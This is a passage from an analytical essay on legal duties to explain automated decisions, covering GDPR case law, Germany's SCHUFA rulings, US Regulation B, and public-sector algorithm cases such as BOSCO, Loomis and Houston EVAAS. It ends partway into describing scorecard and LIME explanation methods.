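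Under paragraph 58, the affected person has a right to a concise and easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. A controller cannot comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, and the complexity of the operations does not excuse the controller from explaining them (paragraph 61).

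Paragraph 62 describes a possible way to do this. For profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent changes in her data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term.

The CJEU did not go through the expert's list item by item, but its reasoning settles part of it. CK is entitled to the personal data, though under the opening words of Article 15 and not as part of the "logic". Disclosing the formula alone would not fulfil the bureau's duty. Other people's scores are third parties' personal data, so CK cannot simply demand them. Her access to the remaining items, the values and the intervals, seems to depend on whether she needs them to understand her result. A good counterfactual would give her much of the information she would get from the intervals.

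Paragraphs 55 and 56 give the test for such points. The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person state her view on an automated decision and contest it, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. An omission is therefore acceptable if she can still contest the decision. The test does not cover helping her to qualify for credit next time, which Wachter and colleagues had also set as an aim for explanations.

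### Why a simple explanation can still be unlawful

A bank would breach its duty under paragraph 59 if it sent Ines its complete model, with all 120 inputs and the calculations that connect them. It is required, not just allowed, to simplify by selecting and grouping the information and translating it into ordinary language.

The words "actually applied" limit how the bureau may simplify its explanation. The claim about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it did not account for the result that led the phone company to refuse CK her contract. In paragraph 65 the Court held that the bureau would have to explain how it had obtained the real profile and any difference between that profile and the result it had shown her. If the only problem was that the bureau had never given CK the profile it made for the phone company, she can demand it as her own personal data under paragraph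 64.

An omission is easy to tell from a false statement in CK's case, but harder in a letter that lists "main reasons". Suppose Ines's postcode took 15 points off her score, her length of employment 12 and her credit commitments 10. Her letter would be inaccurate as a whole, even though each phrase in it is accurate, because it gives the second and third largest factors as the main reasons and leaves out the largest.

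Counterfactuals can mislead in the same way, because true advice about income can conceal how heavily an applicant's age counted against her. Paragraph 62 might allow this if read alone. Paragraph 61 should prevent it, because Ines must also be able to understand which data the bank used. But the Court wrote only that a national judge "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, and a judge who treated paragraph 62 as the full standard would accept many misleading explanations.

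The separate right of access to data makes grouping less dangerous in Europe. If Ines asks for a copy of her data, the bank or the credit bureau has to list all eleven entries behind "existing credit commitments", and she can spot the closed store card. The explanation can stay short because the details are available elsewhere. But this only works if she makes the second request, and a letter with two stock phrases gives her no reason to.

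Surrogate models are harder to reconcile with the judgment, because a surrogate follows its own procedure rather than the one the bank applied. The CJEU did not have to consider this problem. Rerunning the real model with one fact changed avoids it.

### Can the affected person check the explanation?

The Vienna court had feared that the right would be useless if CK could not verify what the bureau told her, because any controller could then supply incorrect information. The CJEU addressed this concern only in part. Paragraph 63 confirms that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but it gives her no general means of checking whether the bureau's explanation of how it used them is correct. She found a contradiction because one account rated her credit as very good and the other had led to her being refused a phone contract. A false explanation consistent with the decision would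 have been much harder to detect.

SAFE Finance Blog, published by a financial research institute in Frankfurt, doubts that the Court helped consumers by rejecting a right to the formula as too complicated for them to follow. Under the heading "No market for domain experts", it objects that a consumer who cannot read a scoring formula might take it to a statistician or consumer association that can, just as a patient can take a scan to a second doctor. With enough customers, experts might offer this as a paid service.

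The objection is a good one, but paragraph 59 establishes only that a controller cannot satisfy its duty by sending just a formula. It does not rule out an authority ordering the controller to disclose part of the formula along with a readable explanation. Still, under the EU guidelines quoted in paragraph 60, a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

### Trade secrets

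A scoring formula can easily qualify as a trade secret. EU law protects information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austria's data protection act went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their own data whenever access would endanger a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data has to submit the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the affected person may see all of the material or only part of it. Recital 63 of the GDPR indicates that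 the outcome should not be a refusal to give the person any information at all.

The controller therefore no longer decides whether secrecy outweighs the explanation. A simplified explanation also avoids much of the conflict between the two. CK has no right to the formula, and she can learn that a longer record at the same address would have changed her result without learning how the bureau models two million other people. The conflict is greater for exact weights and intervals, because a competitor that collected enough of them could rebuild part of the model.

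The Court seems to have had in mind disputes that have already reached an authority or a court, because it took the procedure for inspecting secret material from an earlier case about disclosing personal data to a judge. Read literally, the ruling might require a bank to send its file to the authority every time it withholds something as secret, but the Court is unlikely to have meant that. On the narrower reading, an affected person who is told that information is secret would have to complain before anyone inspected it.

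This gives an odd advantage to a controller that does not plead secrecy. A controller that openly withholds its weights may have to show them to an official, while one that sends a fluent but wrong explanation and doesn't mention secrets avoids that inspection unless the recipient becomes suspicious. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court, and her case then had to go back to Vienna.

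### Germany's SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, had accepted the secrecy argument in 2014, when it ruled that SCHUFA did not have to disclose in full how it calculates creditworthiness. In the University of Oldenburg's *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, the law professor Jürgen Taeger discusses why the judges thought the formula worth protecting as a trade secret.

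By 2025 other German courts were ruling the other way. In November of that year, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had earlier referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU, ruled against the bureau's practice. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a lender rejected a consumer's loan application after SCHUFA gave the consumer a score of 85.96%, and that SCHUFA failed to explain the factors and weights behind the score. The court required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA give a fuller explanation.

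The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject on 21 October 2026 in four cases with almost identical reasoning. The lead case is I ZR 227/25. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, sets out the written reasons in detail.

The claimants had received far more information than CK. In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of them a list of stored data and a table of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. The table gave the date, name and value of each score, a rating level, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each "data type". Data types are groups of related facts, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year or length of credit history. Schebitz (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants still wanted to see the procedure behind these figures.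 The table showed a claimant the risk rating for her recent credit activity, but not whether this had mattered more than the length of her credit history.

In October 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimants more. SCHUFA appealed, and in all four cases the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against it. The Federal Court's reasons, however, are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

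#### Ratings, weights and secrecy

The court held that where a score actually decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the letters of 2023 would not meet this duty. A long table can therefore fail as an explanation, much as a single sentence about equal weighting can, if the reader cannot see from it how her data led to the score.

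SCHUFA had argued that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo reports that the court rejected this as a general defence, so SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. SCHUFA could presumably still make a more specific objection, for example to disclosing one weight to three decimal places, and the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would then apply.

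The German judges took a different approach from the one the CJEU had suggested in paragraph 62. Weights show how the score was calculated, while a counterfactual shows what would have changed it. An applicant who knows only that credit activity counted for a quarter of her score cannot tell whether one fewer card application would have been enough to change the result. She could learn that from a counterfactual, but it would not show how the bureau assessed the rest of her record. Weights are more useful for challenging the score as a whole, and a counterfactual is more useful for disputing a single wrong entry.

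#### Proving that the score decided

The right to this explanation depends on the "determining role" that the CJEU required in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. A rejected customer can hardly prove this role, because she cannot see how the bank made its decision. Rijo notes that the judges named six higher regional courts that had required consumers to prove too much.

They eased the task with a presumption that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a business and the business turned the person down shortly afterwards. The regional court in Bayreuth had already used a similar presumption in April 2025. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the Bayreuth judges thought it highly unusual for a bad SCHUFA result not to lead to a refusal in automated mass business.

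Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and says it reverses the burden of proof. That is probably an overstatement, since according to Nicolas the burden remains in principle with the claimant. If the burden were reversed, SCHUFA would have to prove that its score was not decisive, whereas a factual presumption of this kind ordinarily gives way once the other side raises serious doubt. A bank's note that the applicant had no income might raise enough doubt.

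#### The base score

SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", a percentage that it gives only to the consumer concerned. The court doubted that the right to an explanation covers this score. That doubt follows from the reasoning in the 2023 ruling, because a score that no business receives can hardly determine a business's decision.

This is awkward for consumers because the base score is the one they are most likely to know. CK's case shows what can go wrong when a company acts on a different score from the one the consumer has seen. A German consumer who is refused a loan despite a good base score has reason to ask about the score SCHUFA sent to the lender. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to an explanation of that score if it determined the refusal.

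#### What Dresden has to decide

The four cases return to the court in Dresden, which must hear them again, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) also reports. The court has to examine each score separately to determine whether it was decisive. The claimants must also reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague, and nobody has yet decided who pays their lawyers.

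The hardest question left to the Dresden court is how detailed the explanation must be. Blasek (2025) reports that SCHUFA's older scores used more than 250 criteria across six industry-specific scores, and quotes a description of over 100 of these criteria as partly hard to explain. An explanation that names only a few data types leaves out nearly all of this detail. If SCHUFA told a claimant that "credit activity" had lowered her score, she would not know whether the cause was a credit card, a comparison of loan offers or an enquiry she never made. However, a list of 250 criteria would conflict with paragraph 59. The judges could sensibly ask for the weights of all the data types, but for individual entries only within the one or two types that lowered the score most.

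SCHUFA has meanwhile taken another approach, replacing its old scores with one based on twelve published criteria. A model with twelve inputs needs far less simplification than one with 250. But complaints have continued, and a June report by the German consumer federation vzbv, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), covers those about how transparent and comprehensible the new score is. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, so an explanation that confuses even a small share of them confuses many people.

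#### An explanation only after a refusal

Hubrig objects that the judgments give people a right to look into the algorithm only once it has harmed them. A person who wants to know, before applying for a flat, how SCHUFA weighs her data gets only the basic information. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right of informational self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

This is a fair criticism of the outcome, since an applicant who knew the weights in advance could correct her record or delay an application without first having to lose a flat. It is weaker as a criticism of the court. Article 15 guarantees information about the logic only for decisions covered by Article 22, and the CJEU tied the explanation to the right to contest such a decision, which an applicant cannot do before the decision is made.

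Legislators could close the gap more easily than judges. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft lapsed with the previous parliament. According to Blasek, that draft would have required bureaus to disclose the data they used, the weighting of the criteria that most influence a score, how informative the score is to its users, and who had received it.

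### Reasons without a "how" or a "why"

American creditors have to explain much less to applicants. Regulation B requires an adverse action notice to give specific principal reasons, so a creditor cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or the creditor's internal standards. The regulation's official interpretation adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This wording is close to the CJEU's "actually applied" and serves the same purpose.

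However, the interpretation allows large omissions. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help. A creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

A creditor may not leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was one of the main factors, the creditor has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Ticking the nearest box on the official sample form is not enough either. A creditor that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references". The broader phrase "insufficient credit references" would be wrong, and might lead the applicant to collect references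 that the creditor will ignore.

| What the refused applicant gets | GDPR, after the 2025 and 2026 rulings | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | Yes, as part of an account of which data the controller used | Yes, usually no more than four |
| Direction of each factor | Needed, as far as she cannot understand the result without it | Not required |
| Weights | In Germany, how the bureau rated and weighed each data type | Not required |
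| Formula | Not sufficient as an explanation | Not required |
| Underlying personal data | Yes, through the general right of access | Not in the notice, though she can get her credit report separately |
| What she must show first | That the decision was automated, or that a score was decisive | Only that the creditor took adverse action |

The European explanation contains more information in almost every row, but the American one is far easier to get. A US creditor normally has thirty days to send its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The notice also contains so little about the model that a creditor has hardly any reason to claim trade secrecy. The German claimants received their letters in 2023 and are still waiting to learn what they may ask.

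For Ines, the American notice would also be less useful once it arrived, because the law would let the lender give the reason as just "length of employment". Adding "short" or "long" would tell her which way the factor counted and would take the lender almost no effort. The permission to omit that word seems to protect no legitimate interest, at least where the lender knows which way the factor counted.

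### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed this in two circulars. In May 2022 it took the position that creditors could not use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse missing or vague reasons. In its view, a creditor could not lawfully use a model for credit decisions if it could not identify the specific reasons for them.

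The second circular, of September 2023, dealt with unusual data and the sample form. If a card company cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped and what she bought, the CFPB thought that a general phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough, and that the company would have to give more detail about the behaviour that counted against her.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change creditors' duties, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation and could not add duties to it. In April 2026 the agency issued a rule amending other parts of Regulation B, mainly on discrimination, but left the notice requirements in place. A creditor that uses a model nobody can interpret still has to state accurate and specific principal reasons.

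In practice, applicants have lost the support of the agency's published opinion on how detailed an explanation must be. A lender can now more easily argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough. An applicant still has a good reply in the example of the bank references, which remains in the regulation's appendix and shows that a heading can be too broad even when it is true.

### Is a causal explanation the wrong thing to give?

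All these rules require some account of what produced the decision. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", arguing that the law treats them as protection for people who can do very little with them. Górski would give consumers a justification and leave technical explanations to technicians.

Some of the evidence supports him. The CJEU ruled out formulas and complete descriptions because people would not understand them. The German claimants received pages of scores, rating levels and risk ratings, and still had to go to court to learn what the figures meant. Even a perfect table of weights would not tell a consumer why a bureau should count moving house against her.

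But Górski's argument is strongest against explanations that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already forbids. If "technical explanation" means a formula or a list of every step, the Court, like Górski, considers it useless to CK. The explanation the Court requires can be as simple as telling CK that two more years at the same address would have changed the result. That explanation is causal, but using it takes no technical knowledge.

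CK's case also provides the best reply to the proposal to replace the explanation with a justification. The bureau could have sent her a well-written justification: the phone company contracts only with customers who are likely to pay, the bureau's assessment indicated that CK was unlikely to pay, and the company was therefore entitled to refuse her. This would have contained the facts, the rule and the link between them, which is the structure Górski admires in a court judgment. But it would have hidden the fact that the bureau had two incompatible results for her, which she could have discovered only by asking about the procedure actually applied.

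A duty only to justify decisions would also encourage organisations to pick the reasons that sound best. A lender's lawyers, for example, would leave out the age of an applicant's car and cite her debts instead. The American rule about the age of the car counters this by making the creditor disclose a factor even when the applicant may find it arbitrary, which is when she has most cause to object.

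Górski could answer that he wants true justifications, and that a lender that hid its real reasons would not be giving one. He would then be conceding that a justification depends on a correct causal account. The affected person needs enough of that account to notice when the justification is untrue, so the strongest version of his proposal would add to the present duties rather than replace them. A bank could tell Ines that her five years in the same job lowered her score, and that borrowers with similar records had defaulted more often in its data. She could dispute the first statement with her employment contract, and a regulator could test the second against the bank's records.

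Adding a justification would be harder than it looks, because a justification has to appeal to a rule. Judges can appeal to statutes, but a private lender in most countries may refuse customers for commercial reasons, within the limits of discrimination law and its duty to check that borrowers can repay. It could often justify a refusal by saying that the loan did not fit its appetite for risk. That reason would be true and lawful, but it would not help Ines.

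## Does a public authority owe a fuller explanation?

A public authority usually owes a fuller explanation than a bank does, because it may act only under legal rules. A bank can refuse Ines for commercial reasons, but a benefits office has to name the rule it applied and the facts it relied on, and a court has to be able to check both. Courts disagree about how much an authority must explain when a program makes or shapes the decision. Italy's highest administrative court requires a plain-language account of the legal rule behind the software. Spain's Supreme Court has ordered a ministry to hand over source code, the instructions that programmers write. In the United States, a federal court let teachers challenge secret scores that threatened their jobs, while Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a secret score when sentencing.

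### The duty to give reasons

*What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter by three academics at the University of Copenhagen, compares public authorities' duty to give reasons across Europe. German authorities must state the essential facts and legal grounds of every written decision, and French law requires much the same. Britain has no general duty, but specific statutes impose one on most of the authorities whose decisions people challenge in court. In Denmark the reasons must also be truthful and cover the whole decision. The more a decision interferes with someone's life, and the more discretion the authority has, the fuller its reasons must be.

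The chapter's main example is a Danish parent who stays at home with a sick child and asks the municipality to compensate her for lost earnings. The statute covers "serious, chronic or long-term illness". A proper refusal would name the child's disease, state what makes an illness serious under the statute and explain why this one does not meet that standard. The parent can then answer with a doctor's letter, and a judge can compare the municipality's reading with the statute.

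The three academics would hold software to the same standard and no higher. Like Górski, they compare a program's inner workings to a person's brain activity, which nobody has to describe when giving reasons. They propose an "administrative Turing test", in which a program and a caseworker each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official picks the more convincing draft without knowing which one the program wrote, and signs the final version.

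This test shows which draft reads better, not whether the stated reasons actually produced the program's result. The proposal is still sound where an official signs the reasons and has to defend them, but it offers much less protection where no official reads the case.

### Italy: the rule behind the formula

In 2015 Italy's education ministry used a computer program to assign posts to tens of thousands of newly hired teachers. It sent some of them to provinces far from home, and these teachers complained that lower-ranked colleagues had received better posts. The ministry had given the teachers the results but had not explained how the program produced them.

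The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019, in judgment 2270/2019. It approved of automating large, standardised procedures, but it regarded the program's formula as a legal rule in mathematical form, subject to the ordinary principles of administrative law. The ministry therefore had to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges could follow. The court wanted to know who had designed the program and how, which considerations took priority and which data counted as relevant. The procedure was unlawful simply because nobody could understand how the program had allocated the posts, so the teachers did not have to find a particular mistake.

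In December 2019 the Council of State added two requirements in further cases about teacher postings, including judgment 8472/2019. An official must be able to check the program's result and confirm or reject it, and the program must not discriminate.

Supporters of plain-language explanations can rely on the idea of translation, but someone has to check the translation. The Council of State insisted that judges be able to review the whole automated process, but did not settle whether they need the source code to do so. A lower court had already faced that question in 2017, when the regional administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of the program that handled transfers between schools, although the ministry had already sent a written description.

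### Houston: scores that teachers could not verify

American courts approach the same problem through due process, the constitutional rule that the state must give people fair notice and a hearing before it takes away their liberty or property. A public employee's job can count as property if her contract protects it.

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has added to her pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. Teachers got their scores and some general information about the method. SAS kept the software and its calculations secret even from the district, which admitted it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so.

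In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the teachers' expert had access to far more of the code than any teacher did, but still could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017 the federal court in Houston rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial. The judge accepted that errors could come from data entry or from the code, and found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

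The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The case therefore ended without a final judgment, and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and public records that went into them. The company that made COMPAS refused to disclose how the program weighed those answers and records, citing trade secrecy.

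In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not test whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It considered his chance to correct the inputs enough, provided that judges used the COMPAS score with care. A judge may not rely on the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

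A judge can learn from the warnings to be cautious, but not whether the score in front of her is too high or too low. The court's answer is also hard to reconcile with the way scores work. Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth, but he could not object that the program gave too much weight to his age, because he did not know how much weight it gave. There is little reason to put a score in the report unless it affects the sentence, and if it does, he had a strong case for seeing how the company calculated it.

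### BOSCO: a flag without reasons

The strongest ruling in favour of disclosing source code is the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025). It concerns BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain. Under the regulations, households qualify if their income is below a threshold that depends on their size and circumstances. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

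An applicant's electricity company enters her details into BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program checks them and shows a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. The program gives a reason if it could not complete the check, but not if it finds that she does not qualify. She can complain to the consumer authorities, but she won't know which requirement she failed. Spain's data protection authority concluded in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR.

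Civio, the foundation that brought the case, monitors public institutions and first asked for the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results, but not the code. The ministry handed over a document explaining what the program does and how, and another listing typical applicant situations and how the program would respond to each.

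Two courts considered this sufficient. The Tribunal Supremo overruled them and ordered the ministry to provide the source code. Its main reason was that a functional description of BOSCO could not show "con exactitud y detalle" (exactly and in detail) whether the program's instructions match the legal requirements for the discount. An official's reasons for a decision are in her letter, but the court reasoned that BOSCO's are in the parameters its designers wrote into the code.

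### How a correct summary can hide an error

Suppose the ministry publishes a leaflet correctly stating that, by law, large families qualify for the discount whatever their income, but a programmer has put the income test first and the program stops as soon as an applicant fails it. A mother of four who earns slightly too much then gets a red flag, because the program never checks her family size. The specification may be correct too. The error lies in the order of two instructions, and nobody will find it by reading a description of what the program is supposed to do.

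The government's lawyers had a good answer to examples like this one. The conditions for the discount are in the statute and the regulations, which anyone can read. The mother only has to show that she has a large family, which the consumer authorities can check against the rule. She does not need to prove that the program malfunctioned. On this view the program is just a tool, and a court can correct a wrong decision without looking inside it.

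The answer works for a person who knows the rule and has time to complain. Others will see a red flag from a government system and assume they don't qualify. Each successful complaint corrects only one decision, while the program goes on refusing everyone else in the same position. The Tribunal Supremo called this a multiplying effect. It added that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly, so outsiders who wanted to do so depended heavily on access to the code.

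The dispute over whether BOSCO made errors shows that a description can also mislead a court. The foundation alleged that the program refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it and demanded a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not require. The judge at first instance dismissed the allegations as unfounded, reasoning that the ministry's two documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly. That reasoning assumes that the code follows the documents, which was the point in dispute. No court has since established whether the errors existed.

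However, the foundation identified these alleged errors without the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* dates the discovery to 2019 and presents access to the code as a way to check for more. Complaints and partial disclosure can evidently reveal some faults. The code is most useful for finding those that no applicant has noticed and no test case covers.

Access to source code is also more useful for some systems than for others. BOSCO applies fixed conditions, so a programmer and a lawyer could compare its code with the regulations line by line. A system that has learned from past cases has no line of code that corresponds to a legal provision. The teachers' expert in Houston had some of the code and still could not reproduce a score. To check a system like EVAAS, an expert would also need the data, the exact version of the software and a way to run it.

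In the Danish example, by contrast, deciding whether a child's illness is "serious" takes judgment, and the parent would learn little from code about why the municipality thought it was not. *What's in the Box?* limits its argument mainly to decisions of this type, in which officials prepare a case in writing and look at earlier ones. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once each side's argument is applied only to the systems it fits. Plain legal reasons can be enough when an official makes the judgment and signs it, but when a program applies the conditions by itself, someone outside the authority needs to be able to check that it applies the right ones.

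*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further than the Spanish judges. It proposes that every algorithm public authorities use should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because an algorithm also fixes decisions in advance. The Tribunal Supremo did not accept that BOSCO was a regulation and classified it as a computer program protected by copyright. The court therefore had to weigh the foundation's interest in access against the ministry's objections.

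### Security, secrecy and cost

The ministry objected mainly on security grounds. Its technical experts warned that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to access records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that disclosing source code makes any application's weaknesses more serious.

The Tribunal Supremo accepted that the risk was real but found the argument too broad. If the risk exists for every application, it would justify keeping all public code secret, but the transparency statute requires authorities to weigh the interests in each case. The lower courts had not weighed them. The code itself contained no personal data, and the authority could foresee most security risks and design the program to withstand them. Outside scrutiny might also reveal weaknesses early. The judges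 pointed out that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, even though that app also handled sensitive information.

This reply is convincing for BOSCO, which performs a narrow and predictable task. The conditions for the discount are already public, and any applicant who meets them is entitled to it, even one who set out to meet them. The reply would be weaker for a program that selects tax returns for audit, since people who knew its rules could arrange their affairs to avoid selection.

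On secrecy, the courts reached very different results:

- In Spain the ministry owned the software and had made it for a public purpose. The judges saw little need for copyright to protect an investment that nobody was trying to recover on a market. They suggested that the ministry could limit any harm by restricting how the foundation used the code.
- In Italy the Council of State held that a company which supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.
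- In Houston the judge left the trade secrets alone. If a secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is for the district to stop using it for such decisions.
- In Wisconsin the company kept its secret and the court still used the score.

Many authorities buy their software from companies that compete on a market, and the Spanish reasoning does not resolve this case, which is the hardest. The Italian approach addresses it directly, and the Houston approach gives an authority a reason to settle the matter before it signs a contract. When someone seeks an explanation under the GDPR, an authority that claims secrecy must also follow the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and submit the material it wants to protect to a regulator or court.

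The restrictions suggested in Spain could also defeat the purpose of access. A ban on republishing the code would do little harm, but a strict duty of confidentiality might stop the foundation from describing an error it had found. The judges mentioned both as possible safeguards without choosing between them.

Cost came up most clearly in Houston. The district had told teachers that it could not correct an individual score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district and charge for it, and the rerun might change everybody else's score. The judge was troubled that cost should outweigh accuracy. He was more troubled that the scores depended on one another, and he compared the system to a house of cards. If an error in one teacher's score can alter every other score, no teacher can trust hers unless all the others are right. The need to rerun the whole analysis, which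 made corrections expensive, was therefore also a reason to doubt the scores.

### What has changed since

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stands. Defendants have done better when a program produces evidence for the trial. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of a program that had linked him to a DNA sample, under a confidentiality order. The decision shows that a court can have a company's code examined without publishing it, an option the Wisconsin judges did not use.

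Italy has written much of the Council of State's case law into legislation. Since 2023, its public procurement code has required authorities that automate their tendering procedures to make sure the source code and documentation are available. The requirement covers only procurement, but it addresses vendor secrecy when the authority has the most bargaining power.

Spain's transparency council had changed its mind before the Supreme Court ruled, and by 2024 it was deciding in favour of access to public algorithms. The formal holding in the Court's BOSCO judgment is that transparency may "en ocasiones" (on occasion) require access to source code, and the judges relied heavily on the facts that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons and affects people in need. Civio reads the judgment as applying to any program used by public authorities that affects citizens, which is too broad. An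 authority whose officials review each case and write proper reasons could still argue that a description of its software is enough.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after its first request, and made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. If BOSCO refused someone in 2018, one sentence naming the requirement she had failed would have helped her far sooner, because she needed it to contest her refusal. The code could be used to check whether the program was also refusing others by mistake.

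## How is a complex model reduced to a few reasons?

Every method for picking reasons compares the refused applicant with something else, such as an average applicant, an approved one or an altered copy of her own record. The reasons depend on that comparison as well as on the model. A lender can therefore use one model to produce several different notices for the same applicant, all correctly calculated. US law allows more than one comparison and does not rank them. Some computer scientists would rather avoid the problem by building models simple enough to show people directly.

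### A refusal to explain

Suppose Nora applies for a credit card, and the lender's model uses four facts about her. Her credit history is short. Her utilisation, the share of her card limits she has used, is high. She has missed payments (delinquency), and several lenders have recently checked her record (inquiries).

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) provides the core of this example. A short history and high utilisation add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. To turn this into a decision, we assume that an applicant with none of the four problems scores −6 and that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0. Nora scores −6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the lender refuses her. It must send her an adverse action notice,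 in which it plans to name two reasons.

### Points on a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, tables that give an applicant points for each fact and add them up. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe where the points come from. The lender sorts past borrowers into categories, such as people who used more than 80% of their limits, and calculates for each category:

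weight of evidence = ln (share of defaulters in the category ÷ share of repayers in the category)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 20% of defaulters but only 5% of repayers used that much, the ratio is 4 and the weight is about 1.39. The lender multiplies each weight by a coefficient and converts the result into points. It estimates the coefficients for all the facts together to allow for overlap between them.

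Picking reasons then takes only subtraction:

gapⱼ = āⱼ − aⱼ

The applicant earned aⱼ points for factor j, where more points mean lower risk, and a comparison group averaged āⱼ. The lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the group's average. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of Regulation B, suggests comparing the applicant either with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark or with all applicants.

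The reasons can depend on whether the lender compares an applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant earned 10 points for time at her address and 20 for her payment record. People who only just passed averaged 25 and 30, so her largest gap is 15 points, for her address. All applicants averaged 22 and 45, so her largest gap is 25 points, for her payment record. This could easily happen if many people who only just pass have missed payments. The CFPB accepts either comparison, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of them.

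Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders use these two methods. They add that both pick out the applicant's most extreme weaknesses, which may not be the easiest for her to fix.

An ordinary scorecard could not produce Nora's score, because it gives each category a fixed value. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that using 85% of one's credit limits carries the same weight of evidence on a scorecard for someone with fifteen clean years as for someone with a two-year record and recent arrears. More complex models can let the effect of one fact depend on another, but then the lender has no fixed points to subtract.

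### A simple model fitted around the applicant

One solution is a surrogate model that imitates the complex one only for people similar to the applicant. The best-known program for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It creates many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the real model on each. It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises:

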